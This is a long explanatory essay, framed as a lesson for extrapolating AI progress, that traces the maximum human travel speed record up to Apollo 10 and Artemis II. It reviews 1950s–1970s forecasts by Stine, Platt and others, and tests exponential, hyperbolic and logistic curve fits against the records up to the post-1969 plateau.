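# The 1960s forecasts of ever-faster human travel, the plateau after 1970, and what it means for extrapolating AI progress

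## What is a maximum-speed curve, and what happened to human top speed?

On 26 May 1969, the three astronauts of Apollo 10 entered the atmosphere at just under 40,000 km/h on their way home from a rehearsal for the first Moon landing, and nobody has gone faster since. In April 2026, the crew of Artemis II flew round the Moon, went farther from Earth than anyone before them, and came back at about 39,700 km/h. According to *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026), an article on the space-history news site collectSPACE, only three people have ever travelled faster. They were the crew of Apollo 10, the last of whom died in 2024.

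A maximum-speed curve plots the highest speed at which people have travelled against the date. For well over a century before 1969, the curve rose at an increasing rate. Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s extended it and predicted hypersonic airliners and routine trips to orbit and beyond, but it flattened almost immediately after 1969. The old case still gets attention mainly because people now draw and extend similar curves for the abilities of AI systems. What exactly the speed curve measured is less obvious than it seems, and how much we can learn from the case depends on it.

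### Shapes of growth

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage each year, which makes the doubling time constant. A quantity that grows by 7% a year doubles about every ten years. If it starts at 100, it reaches roughly 200 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 800 after thirty.

*Hyperbolic growth* has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. For example, the quantity 8,000/(80 − t), where t is the number of years since the start, begins at 100 and reaches 200 after 40 years, 400 after 60 and 800 after 70. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in year 80 the formula divides by zero. No speed or population can become infinite, so a hyperbola that fits the past well must fail at some point before that date, but you can't tell from the fit when it will.

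An *S-curve*, or logistic curve, starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. The share of households with a telephone is a typical example. It stayed at a few per cent for years, rose quickly, and then slowly approached nearly all households. The equation is y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and m the date at which the curve is halfway up. The growth rate is r(1 − y/K). When y is only 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of its initial value, and the curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. At the halfway point, the growth rate has fallen by half.

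An *envelope curve* is a line drawn over the best performance of several successive technologies. Steam locomotives, propeller aircraft and jets each improved quickly at first, then more slowly. By extending a line over their top speeds, a forecaster can predict future speed without specifying which machine will reach it. In 1940, for instance, someone could have extended a line over the fastest trains and propeller aircraft and correctly predicted 1,000 km/h for the late 1940s, without knowing anything about rocket engines.

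### Speed relative to what?

Published speed records do not all measure speed relative to the same thing. NASA's *Apollo by the Numbers* (2024), a compendium of mission data, lists two velocities for Apollo 7 at liftoff: an Earth-fixed velocity of zero and a space-fixed velocity of 1,341.7 feet per second, or about 1,470 km/h. The space-fixed velocity was above zero because the launch pad in Florida was already moving east with the Earth's rotation. Engineers also call this inertial velocity, and they measure it against axes that do not rotate with the Earth.

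An aircraft's speed can be measured relative to the ground or to the air. An airliner with an airspeed of 900 km/h and a 150 km/h tailwind covers the ground at 1,050 km/h, but its wings and engines still meet the air at 900 km/h. Aerodynamicists therefore prefer the *Mach number*, which is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, about 1,060 km/h at an airliner's cruising height compared with 1,225 km/h at sea level, so 900 km/h is Mach 0.85 at cruising height and Mach 0.73 near the ground. Flight above Mach 1 is supersonic, and flight above about Mach 5 is hypersonic.

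This makes Mach numbers a poor unit for comparing spacecraft. Artemis II pilot Victor Glover saw Mach 38.89 on his displays during re-entry. collectSPACE converts the same speed to Mach 32 at sea level, and *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown to close out* (Dunn, 2026) gives Mach 33.

Measured against the Sun, the numbers become enormous. The Parker Solar Probe reached 692,000 km/h in December 2024, as Felton (2025), in *The Fastest Speed That Humans Have Traveled Is 39,937.7 Kilometers Per Hour*, reports. A chart that put the probe after Apollo 10 would seem to rescue the rising curve, but the probe carries nobody, and its speed is relative to a different body. By that standard everyone on Earth is already doing about 107,000 km/h. (Popular accounts often get this figure wrong. Science Focus' *What's the fastest speed a human has ever experienced?* has 173,000 km/h,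 and Felton has 152,100,000, which is the Earth's greatest distance from the Sun in kilometres.)

Published figures for the Apollo 10 record differ slightly. Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* gives 39,937.7 km/h, while collectSPACE gives 39,897 km/h and describes it as relative to the Earth's surface. The higher figure is a direct conversion of 36,397 feet per second, which the flight analysis by Szelc (1969), in *Apollo 10 Mission Report Supplement 10*, lists as an inertial velocity, not a ground speed. Szelc's entry data allow a rough conversion to ground speed. The capsule was heading a little north of east at about 24 degrees south, where the Earth's rotation carries the ground east at some 1,500 km/h. Subtracting the part of that motion along the flight path leaves roughly 38,500 km/h over the ground. The 41 km/h gap between the published figures is therefore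 far too small to come from a difference in reference frame, and its origin is unclear.

Guinness World Records also places the maximum at an altitude of 121.9 km. Szelc gives the capsule's speed at that height as 36,314 feet per second and still increasing, then 36,396 feet per second about thirty seconds later, when it had descended to around 90 km.

These details matter because Artemis II fell short of Apollo 10 by only about 250 km/h, a fraction of the correction for the Earth's rotation. The ranking of the two flights holds only if both speeds are in the same frame. Reported speeds for Artemis II also differ. Felton's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?* gives 39,472 km/h, about 220 km/h below collectSPACE's figure.

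### Top speed by date

The entries below are the main record holders on the curve, plus a few machines that never held the overall record but often appear on such charts. Train and aircraft speeds are relative to the ground or the air, and spacecraft speeds are inertial.

| Year | Speed (km/h) | Vehicle | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prehistory | about 5 | Walking | Everyday estimate |
| Before railways | about 70 | Galloping horse, over a short distance | Estimate from modern racehorses |
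| 1829 | 48 | Stephenson's *Rocket*, steam locomotive | Rainhill locomotive trials; slower than a gallop |
| 1903 | 210 | AEG experimental electric railcar, Germany | Test run; accounts differ on the day (27 or 28 October) |
| 1905 | 204.5 (doubtful) | Pennsylvania Special, steam train | Two passing times from separate observers; never verified |
| 1931 | about 656 | Supermarine S.6B, propeller seaplane | Certified air speed record |
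| 1947 | about 1,100 | Bell X-1, rocket plane | Flight test, just above Mach 1 |
| 1961 | about 28,000 | Vostok 1, first crewed orbit | Rounded from NASA's figure for Apollo 7 in a similar orbit |
| 1969 | 39,938 | Apollo 10, return from the Moon | Szelc; Guinness World Records |
| 2026 | 39,693 (no record) | Artemis II, return from the Moon | collectSPACE |

The Pennsylvania Special's claimed speed of 127.1 mph is doubtful because it rests on the times at which two observers, three miles apart in Ohio, noted the train passing. Three miles take 85 seconds at 127 mph and 144 seconds at 75 mph, which is about the speed a sceptical newspaper of the day thought likely. A one-minute disagreement between the two clocks would explain the difference. Even if the claim were true, it would not have been a record, because the German railcar had gone faster two years before.

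Aeroplanes joined the maximum-speed curve late. The Wright brothers' *Flyer III* reached 61 km/h in 1905, and Louis Blériot reached 77 km/h in 1909. The railcar's record stood for most of a decade before a racing car broke it.

The speeds in the table doubled about every 35 years from 1829 to 1903, every 18 years from 1903 to 1947, and every four years from 1947 to 1969. Shrinking doubling times are characteristic of hyperbolic growth, which helps explain why people who plotted these speeds found them exciting. If the 1947–1969 rate had continued until 2026, people would now be travelling at about two-fifths of the speed of light.

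But a plot with so few points doesn't show how uneven the rise was. By early 1961 rocket planes had roughly quadrupled the speed of the X-1. Yuri Gagarin's flight that April then multiplied the record by about six. Over the next eight years the record rose only 42%, all of it from trips to the Moon and back. Apollo 8 made the trip first, in December 1968, and returned at nearly the speed that Apollo 10 reached five months later.

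### Record, military and passenger speeds

Writers on the subject often conflate three curves: the record speed for any crewed vehicle, which the table follows, the speed of military aircraft in operational use, and the speed at which passengers travel. A *record speed* need only be reached once, while a *service speed* is one at which paying passengers or operational crews travel routinely, and it can be much lower. In 1955 a French locomotive reached 331 km/h and badly damaged the track. A specially modified TGV, a French high-speed train, set the current record for wheeled trains of 574.8 km/h in 2007, while passenger TGVs run at up to 320 km/h.

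The speed record for crewed vehicles levelled off in 1969. A record can never fall, so the curve doesn't show that people later travelled more slowly. After the last Apollo flight in December 1972, nobody returned from the Moon for more than fifty years, and the fastest travellers in any given year were people coming down from Earth orbit at around 28,000 km/h. Astronauts have worn a "Mach 25" patch since the early days of the space shuttle, and that number stayed roughly right until the Artemis II crew replaced it with 39. A plot of the top speed in each year would drop by nearly a third after 1972 and then stay roughly flat for decades.

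The top speed of military aircraft levelled off slightly earlier, in the mid-1960s. The American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft entered service in January 1966 and cruised above Mach 3. An SR-71 set the standing record for crewed jet aircraft, 3,530 km/h, in July 1976, but the plateau began earlier, because the type had already been in service for ten years. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 for good in 1998 and has not announced a faster crewed successor. Top speed can also overstate operational speed, since many fighters can exceed Mach 1 only in short bursts, with afterburners that burn extra fuel in the exhaust. The F-22, one of the few that can stay supersonic without them, does so at about Mach 1.5. The SR-71 was unusual in holding its top speeds for long stretches, and the Air Force had only a few dozen.

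The passenger curve flattened first. Jet airliners arrived in the late 1950s, and by about 1960 they were cruising at around 900 km/h, much as they do today. Concorde was the exception, carrying a small number of passengers at about Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003. When it stopped flying, the fastest scheduled service fell back to the speed of 1960. *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (1972), a joint US government study by DoD, NASA and DOT, plotted the speed trends of military and transport aircraft separately and noted that transports were falling further behind. It also predicted that supersonic airliners would bring another step up.

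Some vehicles kept getting faster. A British jet-powered car broke the sound barrier on land in 1997, and a Japanese magnetic-levitation train reached 603 km/h in 2015. But aircraft had passed those speeds decades earlier, so neither raised the overall curve. The record that determined the curve was still rising in the late 1960s, although ordinary airline speeds had hardly changed for most of a decade.

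## Who extrapolated the speed curve, and what did they predict?

### The Air Force curve of 1953

The earliest extension of the speed curve that was reportedly put to official use dates from 1953, though the evidence is second-hand. G. Harry Stine says in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from his essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" (1961), that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it to persuade people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should get moving. By extending the line, they forecast orbital velocity for late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed at which a craft can coast away from the Earth for good, shortly after that.

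Both forecasts were right. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957, travelling at about 8,000 metres per second according to the Soviet announcement reprinted in Air Force Magazine (2007). The Soviet probe Luna 1 reached escape velocity in January 1959.

Stine had a plausible source inside the Air Force. He was a rocket engineer who had worked at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico, and by 1961 he was closely associated with William O. Davis, a former chief of the office. But he published the story only after both dates had passed, and independent confirmation is hard to find. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, repeats the story but takes it from *The Spike*, Damien Broderick's 1997 book on accelerating technology. Broderick quotes Stine's essay at length in *STINE* (1997), an extract he posted to a mailing list, so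 Stine is probably the source of Kelly's version too.

An official history released in 2025 by the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, dates the first American space programme of any sort to 1954 and describes the earlier background as obscure even to specialists. This fits Stine's account of officers arguing for a programme that did not yet exist, but it is not evidence that they drew a chart. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research did take up forecasting later, but its *Long Range Forecasting Methodology* (1967), the proceedings of a symposium, lists a chart of computer speeds among its illustrations and none of vehicle speeds.

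The forecast is less mysterious than The Technium suggests. The essay holds that the curve outdid the experts, since none of the necessary technology existed in 1953. Its aircraft records end with 1,215 km/h in that year, and orbital speed is about 23 times that. Reaching it by 1957 would have taken four and a half doublings in four years, which no sensible extension of those records would give. Rockets were already much closer. In 1949 a two-stage rocket fired from White Sands reached about 8,300 km/h, fewer than two doublings short of orbital speed. The Air Force had also been paying a contractor since 1951 to work on an intercontinental missile, later named Atlas, and such a missile must reach around nine-tenths of orbital speed. Officers who knew about Atlas had better grounds than a curve for expecting a satellite.

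### Stine's forecast for 1982

Stine then drew his own curve, which went much further. Its points, in miles per hour, begin with walking at 4 and running at 10 in 30,000 BC. A man on horseback does 30 in about 2000 BC, ships reach 40 by 1800, and trains go from 10 in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes start at 30 in 1903 and reach 200 in the 1920s, 500 in the late 1930s, Mach 1 in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. He noticed that each kind of vehicle improved steeply, then levelled off near its practical limit, and that a new kind then took over. The combined line therefore kept getting steeper, forming what is called an envelope curve, though Stine didn't use that term.

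Several of the points are wrong. No sailing ship came near 40 mph in 1800, and the fastest clippers reached perhaps 25 mph half a century later. Stephenson's *Rocket* had already reached 30 mph in 1829. The 128 mph train is the Pennsylvania Special, which was timed by two clocks of doubtful accuracy, and nobody flew at Mach 2 until November 1953. These errors make little difference to the forecast, because the corrected points also curve upwards.

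The trouble lies in how he extrapolated the curve. On ordinary graph paper, it was almost flat for thousands of years and then shot up. He redrew it on semi-logarithmic paper, where exponential growth makes a straight line. The line still bent upwards, which meant that speed had grown faster than exponentially. He then made the time axis logarithmic too, and reversed it, which stretches out recent years and squeezes remote ones together, but the line still turned up. He concluded that the curve, like a hyperbola, was heading for infinity, and that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", though he added that it might happen sooner.

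Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach the speeds the curve predicted for 1982. He reasoned that because the curve required them, a major scientific breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years. This went much further than the Air Force forecast. In 1953 engineers knew how a rocket could reach orbit, but not when one would or at what cost. Stine's only evidence for a breakthrough was the curve itself.

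Stine had some reason to distrust caution, though, because by 1961 every revision he had made to his forecasts had moved the date earlier. Judith Merril, the science-fiction editor who reprinted the essay, notes in her introduction that soon after Sputnik he expected the first man in orbit in 1967. Stine admits that he and other science-fiction writers had once used a plain exponential and put space flight at around 1975.

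Speed was only one of several quantities that Stine expected to go to infinity before 2000. The others included:

- **Energy.** By 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the entire Sun generates. That is about 40 trillion times what the whole of humanity used in that year. He thought it highly probable that someone had already achieved controlled fusion in the laboratory and that it would be on the market within years, but no fusion plant sells electricity even now.
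- **Lifespan.** Anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. American life expectancy has in fact risen from about 70 years to 79 since he wrote.
- **Computers.** By 1970 engineers might build a machine with as many circuits as the human brain, which he put at four billion.

Stine warned writers against extending one curve while holding everything else constant, and he understandably found the agreement between his own curves reassuring. A spacecraft near the speed of light needs enormous amounts of energy, and his energy curve predicted that it would be available. Broderick calculates that pushing 100 tons to 99.99% of the speed of light would take more than 220 million megatons of TNT equivalent, though the standard formula gives about 150 million. The Sun puts out that much in roughly two milliseconds. But the energy forecast offered no independent support for the speed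 forecast, because Stine had reached both by the same method and they were likely to share the same errors.

### Engineers and professional forecasters

Aircraft engineers expected less than Stine, but they also assumed that speeds would keep rising. In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, a Boeing paper, Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) thought that supersonic airliners would probably come to carry most long-haul traffic. They wrote that past technical progress should guide any estimate of the future, and that aircraft, which had gone from wood and fabric to aluminium in thirty years, might soon be made of steel. But they treated economics and the sonic boom as major problems, neither of which Stine's method could represent.

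Others were already designing for hypersonic speeds. Pietrangeli (1961), writing for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, proposed an airliner with ramjets arranged to provide lift as well as thrust. Ramjets are engines that use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air. A speaker on *Check 6 Revisits*, an Aviation Week podcast about the magazine's archive, says people generally expected experimental aircraft to keep getting faster until they became spacecraft. A 1960s film about the X-15 rocket plane ended with the aircraft in orbit, although the real X-15 could not come close to orbital speed.

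Forecasting was becoming a profession in the same years. Ralph Lenz, an Air Force planner, published a report on forecasting methods in 1962 that used the speeds of military aircraft to forecast those of airliners. Herman Kahn left the RAND Corporation to found the Hudson Institute, which studied the future, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The OECD published Erich Jantsch's survey of forecasting techniques the same year. In *Turning point*, Robert Ayres (2006) cites a 1968 chapter and a 1969 textbook in which he had defended envelope curves. He associates that defence with the argument that an economy has inertia and is hard to deflect, so a past trend is more likely to continue than to break. This is a much weaker claim than Stine's, and accepting it did not require believing in near-infinite speeds by 1982.

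The method remained in use for some years after the trend ended. In August 1974, *Technology Forecasting and Assessment*, a handbook of methods from the Canadian Ministry of State for Science and Technology, still gave speed curves running "from jets to supersonic speed" as an example of what forecasters could project. The human speed record was then five years old, and Congress had stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971. The handbook justified confidence in such projections on the grounds that physical constraints set finite limits to technology, whereas Stine had seen no limits in the same curve.

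Popular writers made bolder forecasts. In 1973 F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who later changed his name to FM-2030, predicted hypersonic planes by the late 1980s. Broderick quotes his claim that they would "zip you anywhere on the planet in less than forty minutes". The farthest destination on Earth is about 20,000 km away, so the plane would have to average more than 30,000 km/h. That is faster than a satellite in low orbit, which takes about 44 minutes to go halfway round the world. At that speed, the plane would have to push itself downwards the whole way to avoid climbing into a higher orbit. It would have to cruise even faster to allow time for take-off and landing.

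### Platt and Cockburn expect a change

At least one scientist predicted the plateau. In *The Step to Man*, an article in *Science*, the University of Chicago biophysicist John Platt (1965) asked how long the acceleration of speed could go on, and answered that "it is finished". The article was part of a wider argument that growth in many fields would soon level off in S-curves.

Platt made two arguments about speed, one physical and one about usefulness. He wrote that people switch from land to air transport at about 100 mph, and leave the air at about 17,000 mph because they are in orbit. After that there is no faster medium for travel between two places on Earth. His second argument was that faster travel would matter less than it had before. A trip round the world used to take months under sail, while in 1965 a jet could reach almost any point in less than a day. Platt doubted that cutting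 this to six hours with a supersonic airliner, or to one hour with a rocket, could ever make as much difference again, because travel time no longer constrained most worldwide plans.

Strictly speaking, he was early, because people leaving the Earth can exceed orbital speed and the Apollo flights had not yet happened. He knew about the plans for those flights and didn't think they changed his conclusion.

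Platt applied the same reasoning to computers, with much less success. He estimated that they had become roughly 100,000 times better in twenty years. Their designers could see a further factor of 10 or 100 but did not seem to expect another 100,000 in the next twenty. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and he thought that this limit was no longer far off. The fastest machines did not gain another factor of 100,000 by 1985, but they gained several hundred and continued to improve for decades, because engineers made the parts smaller, put them closer together and ran many at once. The speed of light was a real limit in both cases, but Platt could infer little from it about how much improvement was still possible or how far designers could get by other means.

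Robert Cockburn of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aircraft research centre, also doubted that the trend would continue. In *A New Phase in Aviation?*, he wrote that the speeds of military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for over fifty years. At that rate, the 900 km/h airliners of 1960 would have given way to 1,800 km/h ones by 1970 and 3,600 km/h ones by 1980. But he argued that the factors behind the doubling had changed and that economic considerations increasingly dominated innovation, so forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. He was more cautious than Platt, and his doubt was based on cost, while Platt's was based mainly on the shrinking value of time saved.

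### Hits and misses

The table compares the forecasts with what happened. Merril's introduction is the source for the forecasts by I. M. Levitt, who directed the Fels Planetarium in Philadelphia, and by *Look* magazine, which pooled the opinions of scientists and other informed people.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Air Force curve, as Stine describes it: orbital velocity in late 1957, escape velocity soon after | October 1957 and January 1959, both without a crew |
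| After Sputnik | Levitt: a person in space by 1968, on the Moon about 2000 | 1961 and 1969 |
| Early 1958 | *Look*: a person in orbit between 1970 and 1980, on the Moon in the 1990s | 1961 and 1969 |
| January 1960 | *Look*: people in orbit by the end of 1961, on the Moon between 1967 and 1969 | 1961 and 1969 |
| 1961 | Stine: a crew in orbit in 1961 | April 1961 |
| 1961 | Stine: near-infinite speed by 1982 | Record unchanged since 1969 |
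| 1962 | Goodmanson and Romberg: supersonic airliners carry most long-haul traffic | They never carried more than a tiny share |
| 1965 | Platt: the rise in speed is over | A further 42% by 1969, then nothing |
| 1973 | Esfandiary: hypersonic airliners in the late 1980s | None |

Stine also expected crews to reach escape velocity "much sooner than anyone believes possible". No crew has ever quite reached it. A trip to the Moon requires slightly less speed, and Apollo 8 was within 1% of escape velocity when it left Earth orbit in 1968.

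Until 1961, forecasters usually erred by expecting progress to be too slow, so anyone who extended a steepening curve looked wise. But the best forecast in the table is probably the one *Look* published in January 1960, which got the timing of both the first orbital flight and the Moon landing right. The magazine had asked well-informed people. Its forecast two years earlier had missed the orbital flight by about a decade and the landing by more than two. In between, NASA had chosen its first astronauts, and Soviet probes had hit the Moon and photographed its far side. News of these programmes probably improved the forecast more than any theory of growth did.

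The forecasts that failed after 1969 mostly lacked a programme of that kind. No known means of propulsion could reach Stine's near-infinite speed, and nobody was building Esfandiary's hypersonic airliner. The supersonic airliner was the exception. Two governments paid for Concorde and it worked, but few airlines wanted it. The X-15 had seemed to lead towards orbit but stopped well short, reaching Mach 6.7 with William Knight as pilot in October 1967. Nearly half a century later, the Mitchell Institute's *Hypersonic Power Projection* still called the future of hypersonic flight uncertain.

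### Later judgments

*Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) used aeroplane speed as a case study and compared eight forecasting models.

Broderick was Stine's harshest critic. He called the trend curves "totally bogus", lines drawn through four or five unrelated histories, and compared them to athletics, where runners keep breaking records but nobody will ever run a mile in a tenth of a second. The comparison is good because it shows that a quantity can keep improving while its limits stay fixed. But the objection about unrelated histories would also rule out extrapolations that worked. A line through trains, propeller aircraft and jets joins unrelated machines too, and for over a century people who extended such lines would often have been right. Stine's mistake was to assume that another machine would always arrive, and sooner each time.

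Stine never took the forecast back. In *PREDICTION*, another post to the same list, Broderick (1996) reported that he had asked Stine about it and that Stine had replied, "Science Fiction is STILL too conservative". This was also the title of Stine's follow-up article, which Broderick dates to 1986 and describes as far more timid. In it, Stine dropped the most extravagant trends and hoped instead that in a hundred years people everywhere would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature. This closely follows a line that Kahn had published in 1976, except that Kahn had allowed two hundred years. Broderick thought that a plausible future might resemble some of Stine's projections if one added another 50 or 100 years, and he expected technological change to become explosive around the middle of the twenty-first century.

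Ayres, by contrast, became less confident about growth. In 2006 he still described himself as a technological optimist, but he no longer thought that anyone could take exponential growth until 2100 for granted. He called perpetual growth "a pious hope for the future", which the past encouraged but nothing in nature guaranteed. He pointed out that the efficiency with which Americans turned fuel into useful work had improved enormously before about 1970 and much more slowly afterwards. He believed that this improvement had driven much of their economic growth, and he warned that US growth could soon cease altogether. Growth has since stopped only during the recessions of 2008–09 and 2020, so his warning has not come true. His sketch of the world in 2100 includes magnetic-levitation trains running at 300 to 500 km/h, and travel that is more expensive and less pleasant than it was in 2006.

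## How does an envelope-curve forecast work, and could the data of the 1960s have shown the plateau coming?

An envelope-curve forecast begins with a measure of performance, such as top speed, that does not depend on how a machine works. The forecaster plots the S-curve of each kind of machine on that measure, draws a smooth line that touches each curve in turn, and extends the line into the future. To do this, the forecaster must assume that some new kind of machine will always arrive to continue the line.

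In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a guide written for NATO's aerospace advisers, Hetman (1977) describes this assumption as a kind of inertia, in which the newest system takes over before engineers have exhausted the old one. He writes that the method's main advantage is that it avoids the levelling-off that appears in forecasts of a single technology. Ayres defended envelope curves on the same grounds in the late 1960s, arguing that people who study one technology err because they miss its successors.

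In April 1939 a German Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h, a record for piston-engined aircraft that stood for thirty years. An engineer who fitted an S-curve to the speeds of propeller aircraft in 1939 could have correctly predicted that they would get little faster and still have badly underestimated how fast aircraft would fly, because jets and rocket planes passed 1,000 km/h before the end of the 1940s.

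Hetman had doubts about the method. He noted that writers had repeated the same few examples for a decade, and he expected the envelope itself to level off in the long run. One of the speed charts in his guide runs from express trains through jets and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000.

### Constant doubling

The simplest way to extend the envelope is to assume a constant doubling time. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 48 km/h (30 mph) in 1903, and Gagarin orbited at about 28,000 km/h (17,500 mph) in 1961. That is a 583-fold increase, or 9.2 doublings in 58 years, one every 6.3 years. Another 65 years at the same rate would add 10.3 doublings and give a speed of about 35 million km/h (22 million mph) in 2026, which is about 3% of the speed of light and nearly 900 times the actual record.

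From 1961 to 1969 the record rose by only 42%, which implies a doubling time of about 16 years. This might have warned a forecaster who had been using 6.3 years, although that figure depends heavily on the starting point. The fastest vehicle of 1903 was the German electric railcar, at 210 km/h. If the line starts there, the doubling time becomes 8.2 years and the forecast for 2026 falls by four-fifths. Stephenson's *Rocket* reached the same 48 km/h as the Wright brothers, but in 1829. Starting from the *Rocket* gives a doubling time of 14.4 years, which is close enough to 16 that the 1960s hardly look like a slowdown.

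### How to get a date for infinity

Stine's curve rose faster than any exponential, and the axes he chose explain how he arrived at a date. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so anyone who wants a logarithmic time axis that runs backwards must count the years before some chosen date T. A straight line on such a graph, with speed also on a logarithmic scale, has the equation

log v = log A − k log(T − t), or equivalently v = A/(T − t)^k,

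where v is speed, t is the date, and A and k are constants that set the height and slope of the line. This is hyperbolic growth, with speed multiplied by 2^k every time the remaining time until T halves.

A forecaster who picks T to draw the axis has therefore already picked the date when the forecast speed becomes infinite, provided the points fall on a straight line. If they still bend upwards, as Stine's did, an earlier T will straighten them. This fits his remark that near-infinite speeds might come before 1982.

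With k = 3 and T at the start of 1982, a curve that passes through Gagarin's flight reaches the speed of light about seven and a half months before T. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of curve to world population, and their curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s.

### Three curves fitted to the records

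Suppose a forecaster in 1961 had five speeds: 48 km/h in 1829, 210 in 1903, 656 in 1931, 1,100 in 1947 and 28,000 in 1961. A forecaster in 1969 could add Apollo 10's speed. The table gives the results of fitting three kinds of curve to the logarithms of these speeds by least squares. Using logarithms makes an error by a factor of two count equally at any speed.

| Curve | Records up to 1961 | Records up to 1969 |
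|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Doubles every 17.7 years; 58,000 km/h in 2026 | Doubles every 15.2 years; 151,000 km/h in 2026 |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite speed in about 1963 | Infinite speed in about 1978 |
| Logistic | No finite ceiling | No finite ceiling |

The hyperbola fits the five records up to 1961 best, with a typical error of about 20%, while the exponential is typically off by a factor of nearly three. But the hyperbola is also the first to fail, since it reaches infinite speed in 1963, two years after the last data point. Adding Apollo 10 to the data moves that date to 1978, but any date from 1975 to 1990 fits almost as well.

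The exponential passes far below Gagarin's flight, and it is only by luck that its forecast for 2026 is just 45% above the true record. Adding Apollo 10 makes the forecast worse, because a second high point at the end pulls the whole line up, even though speed had grown much more slowly between the last two points than just before them. The earlier figure of 35 million km/h also came from an exponential, but it was about 600 times the forecast without Apollo 10 because that line ran straight from the Wright brothers to Gagarin and ignored all the other data.

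Fitting a logistic curve gives no finite ceiling in either case. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve starts out straight and can only bend downwards, while the speed records bend upwards overall. Raising the ceiling therefore keeps improving the fit, and as the ceiling approaches infinity, the curve becomes an exponential.

### Why the ceiling stays hidden

To locate the ceiling of a logistic curve early on, a forecaster has to detect a small slowdown in growth. When speed is at 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 5% below the initial rate. The speed record grew an average of 2% a year from 1829 to 1903, then 4% to 1931, 3% to 1947, 26% to 1961 and 4.5% to 1969. These rates vary more than tenfold, so nobody could have detected a 5% shortfall in them.

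Cleaner data would not necessarily help. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling and then slow. Before that point, a forecaster with infinitely many exact measurements still couldn't tell whether the ceiling was three times the current level or a thousand times. They also fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the real turning point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast.

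They give peak oil as a real example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have been announcing an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. These forecasters had more to go on than most people extrapolating speed, because they had plenty of data and good reason to believe that the total amount of oil was finite.

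Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the size of the error by simulating thousands of logistic curves with a little random noise and fitting them at different stages. With 5% of the curve visible, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of its true value when the fitting method matched the noise in the data. Nonlinear least squares, a more common method, had a smaller median error, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. The bias lasted until 30–40% of the curve was visible, but estimates of the growth rate were roughly right from early on.

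These simulations favored the forecaster, because the growth really was logistic and there were fifty data points. *Forecasting: theory and practice* (2020) is even more cautious. It cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint, and warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows.

This bias towards early ceilings matters because one logistic fit from 1969 would have looked brilliant. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three points are enough to determine it. If it is drawn through the speeds of 1947, 1961 and 1969 themselves, without taking logarithms, it levels off at about 41,600 km/h, only 4% above the record that still stands. But the same recipe would have failed earlier:

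- **In 1947**, the records of 1903, 1931 and 1947 give a ceiling of about 2,700 km/h. The American X-2 rocket plane passed that in 1956, and Gagarin exceeded it tenfold.
- **In 1961**, the records of 1931, 1947 and 1961 give no ceiling at all.

Someone who trusted the 1969 result would have been right, but nothing in the data was a reason to trust it more than the 1947 result.

Trying more kinds of curve doesn't solve the problem either. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models from the literature and tested them on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than to pick the best one, and suggested combining forecasts. Murthy and Staib compared their eight models of aeroplane speed in 1984, when the SR-71's record was already eight years old. By then a forecaster could see the slowdown, so even a good fit to the full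 history would be little evidence that the same model would have worked in the 1960s.

A forecaster can also take the ceiling from physics instead of estimating it. Another chart in Hetman's guide uses orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, as the natural limit for American combat aircraft. Its logistic curve gives about 2,500 km/h for 1960, which is reasonable for the fastest combat aircraft of the time, then 4,400 for 1970, 7,400 for 1980 and almost 25,000 for 2026. Orbital speed was a sensible physical limit for flight around the Earth, but crewed jets stopped at about an eighth of it, with the SR-71's record of 3,530 km/h.

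### What error bands would have shown

All these fits give a single line, with no estimate of its error. In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond published a method that gives a range. Howell, Berleant and colleagues (2021), in *Is technological progress a random walk?*, explain that the method treats progress as a random walk with drift. The logarithm of performance rises by an average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks.

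The uncertainty has two sources. Shocks will continue to arrive, and the forecaster has only estimated the average growth rate from a limited past. In the simplest version, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

σ²(τ + τ²/M),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and M is the number of years of past data. The first term covers future shocks. The second covers the error in the estimated growth rate, which builds up every year and therefore grows with the square of the time ahead.

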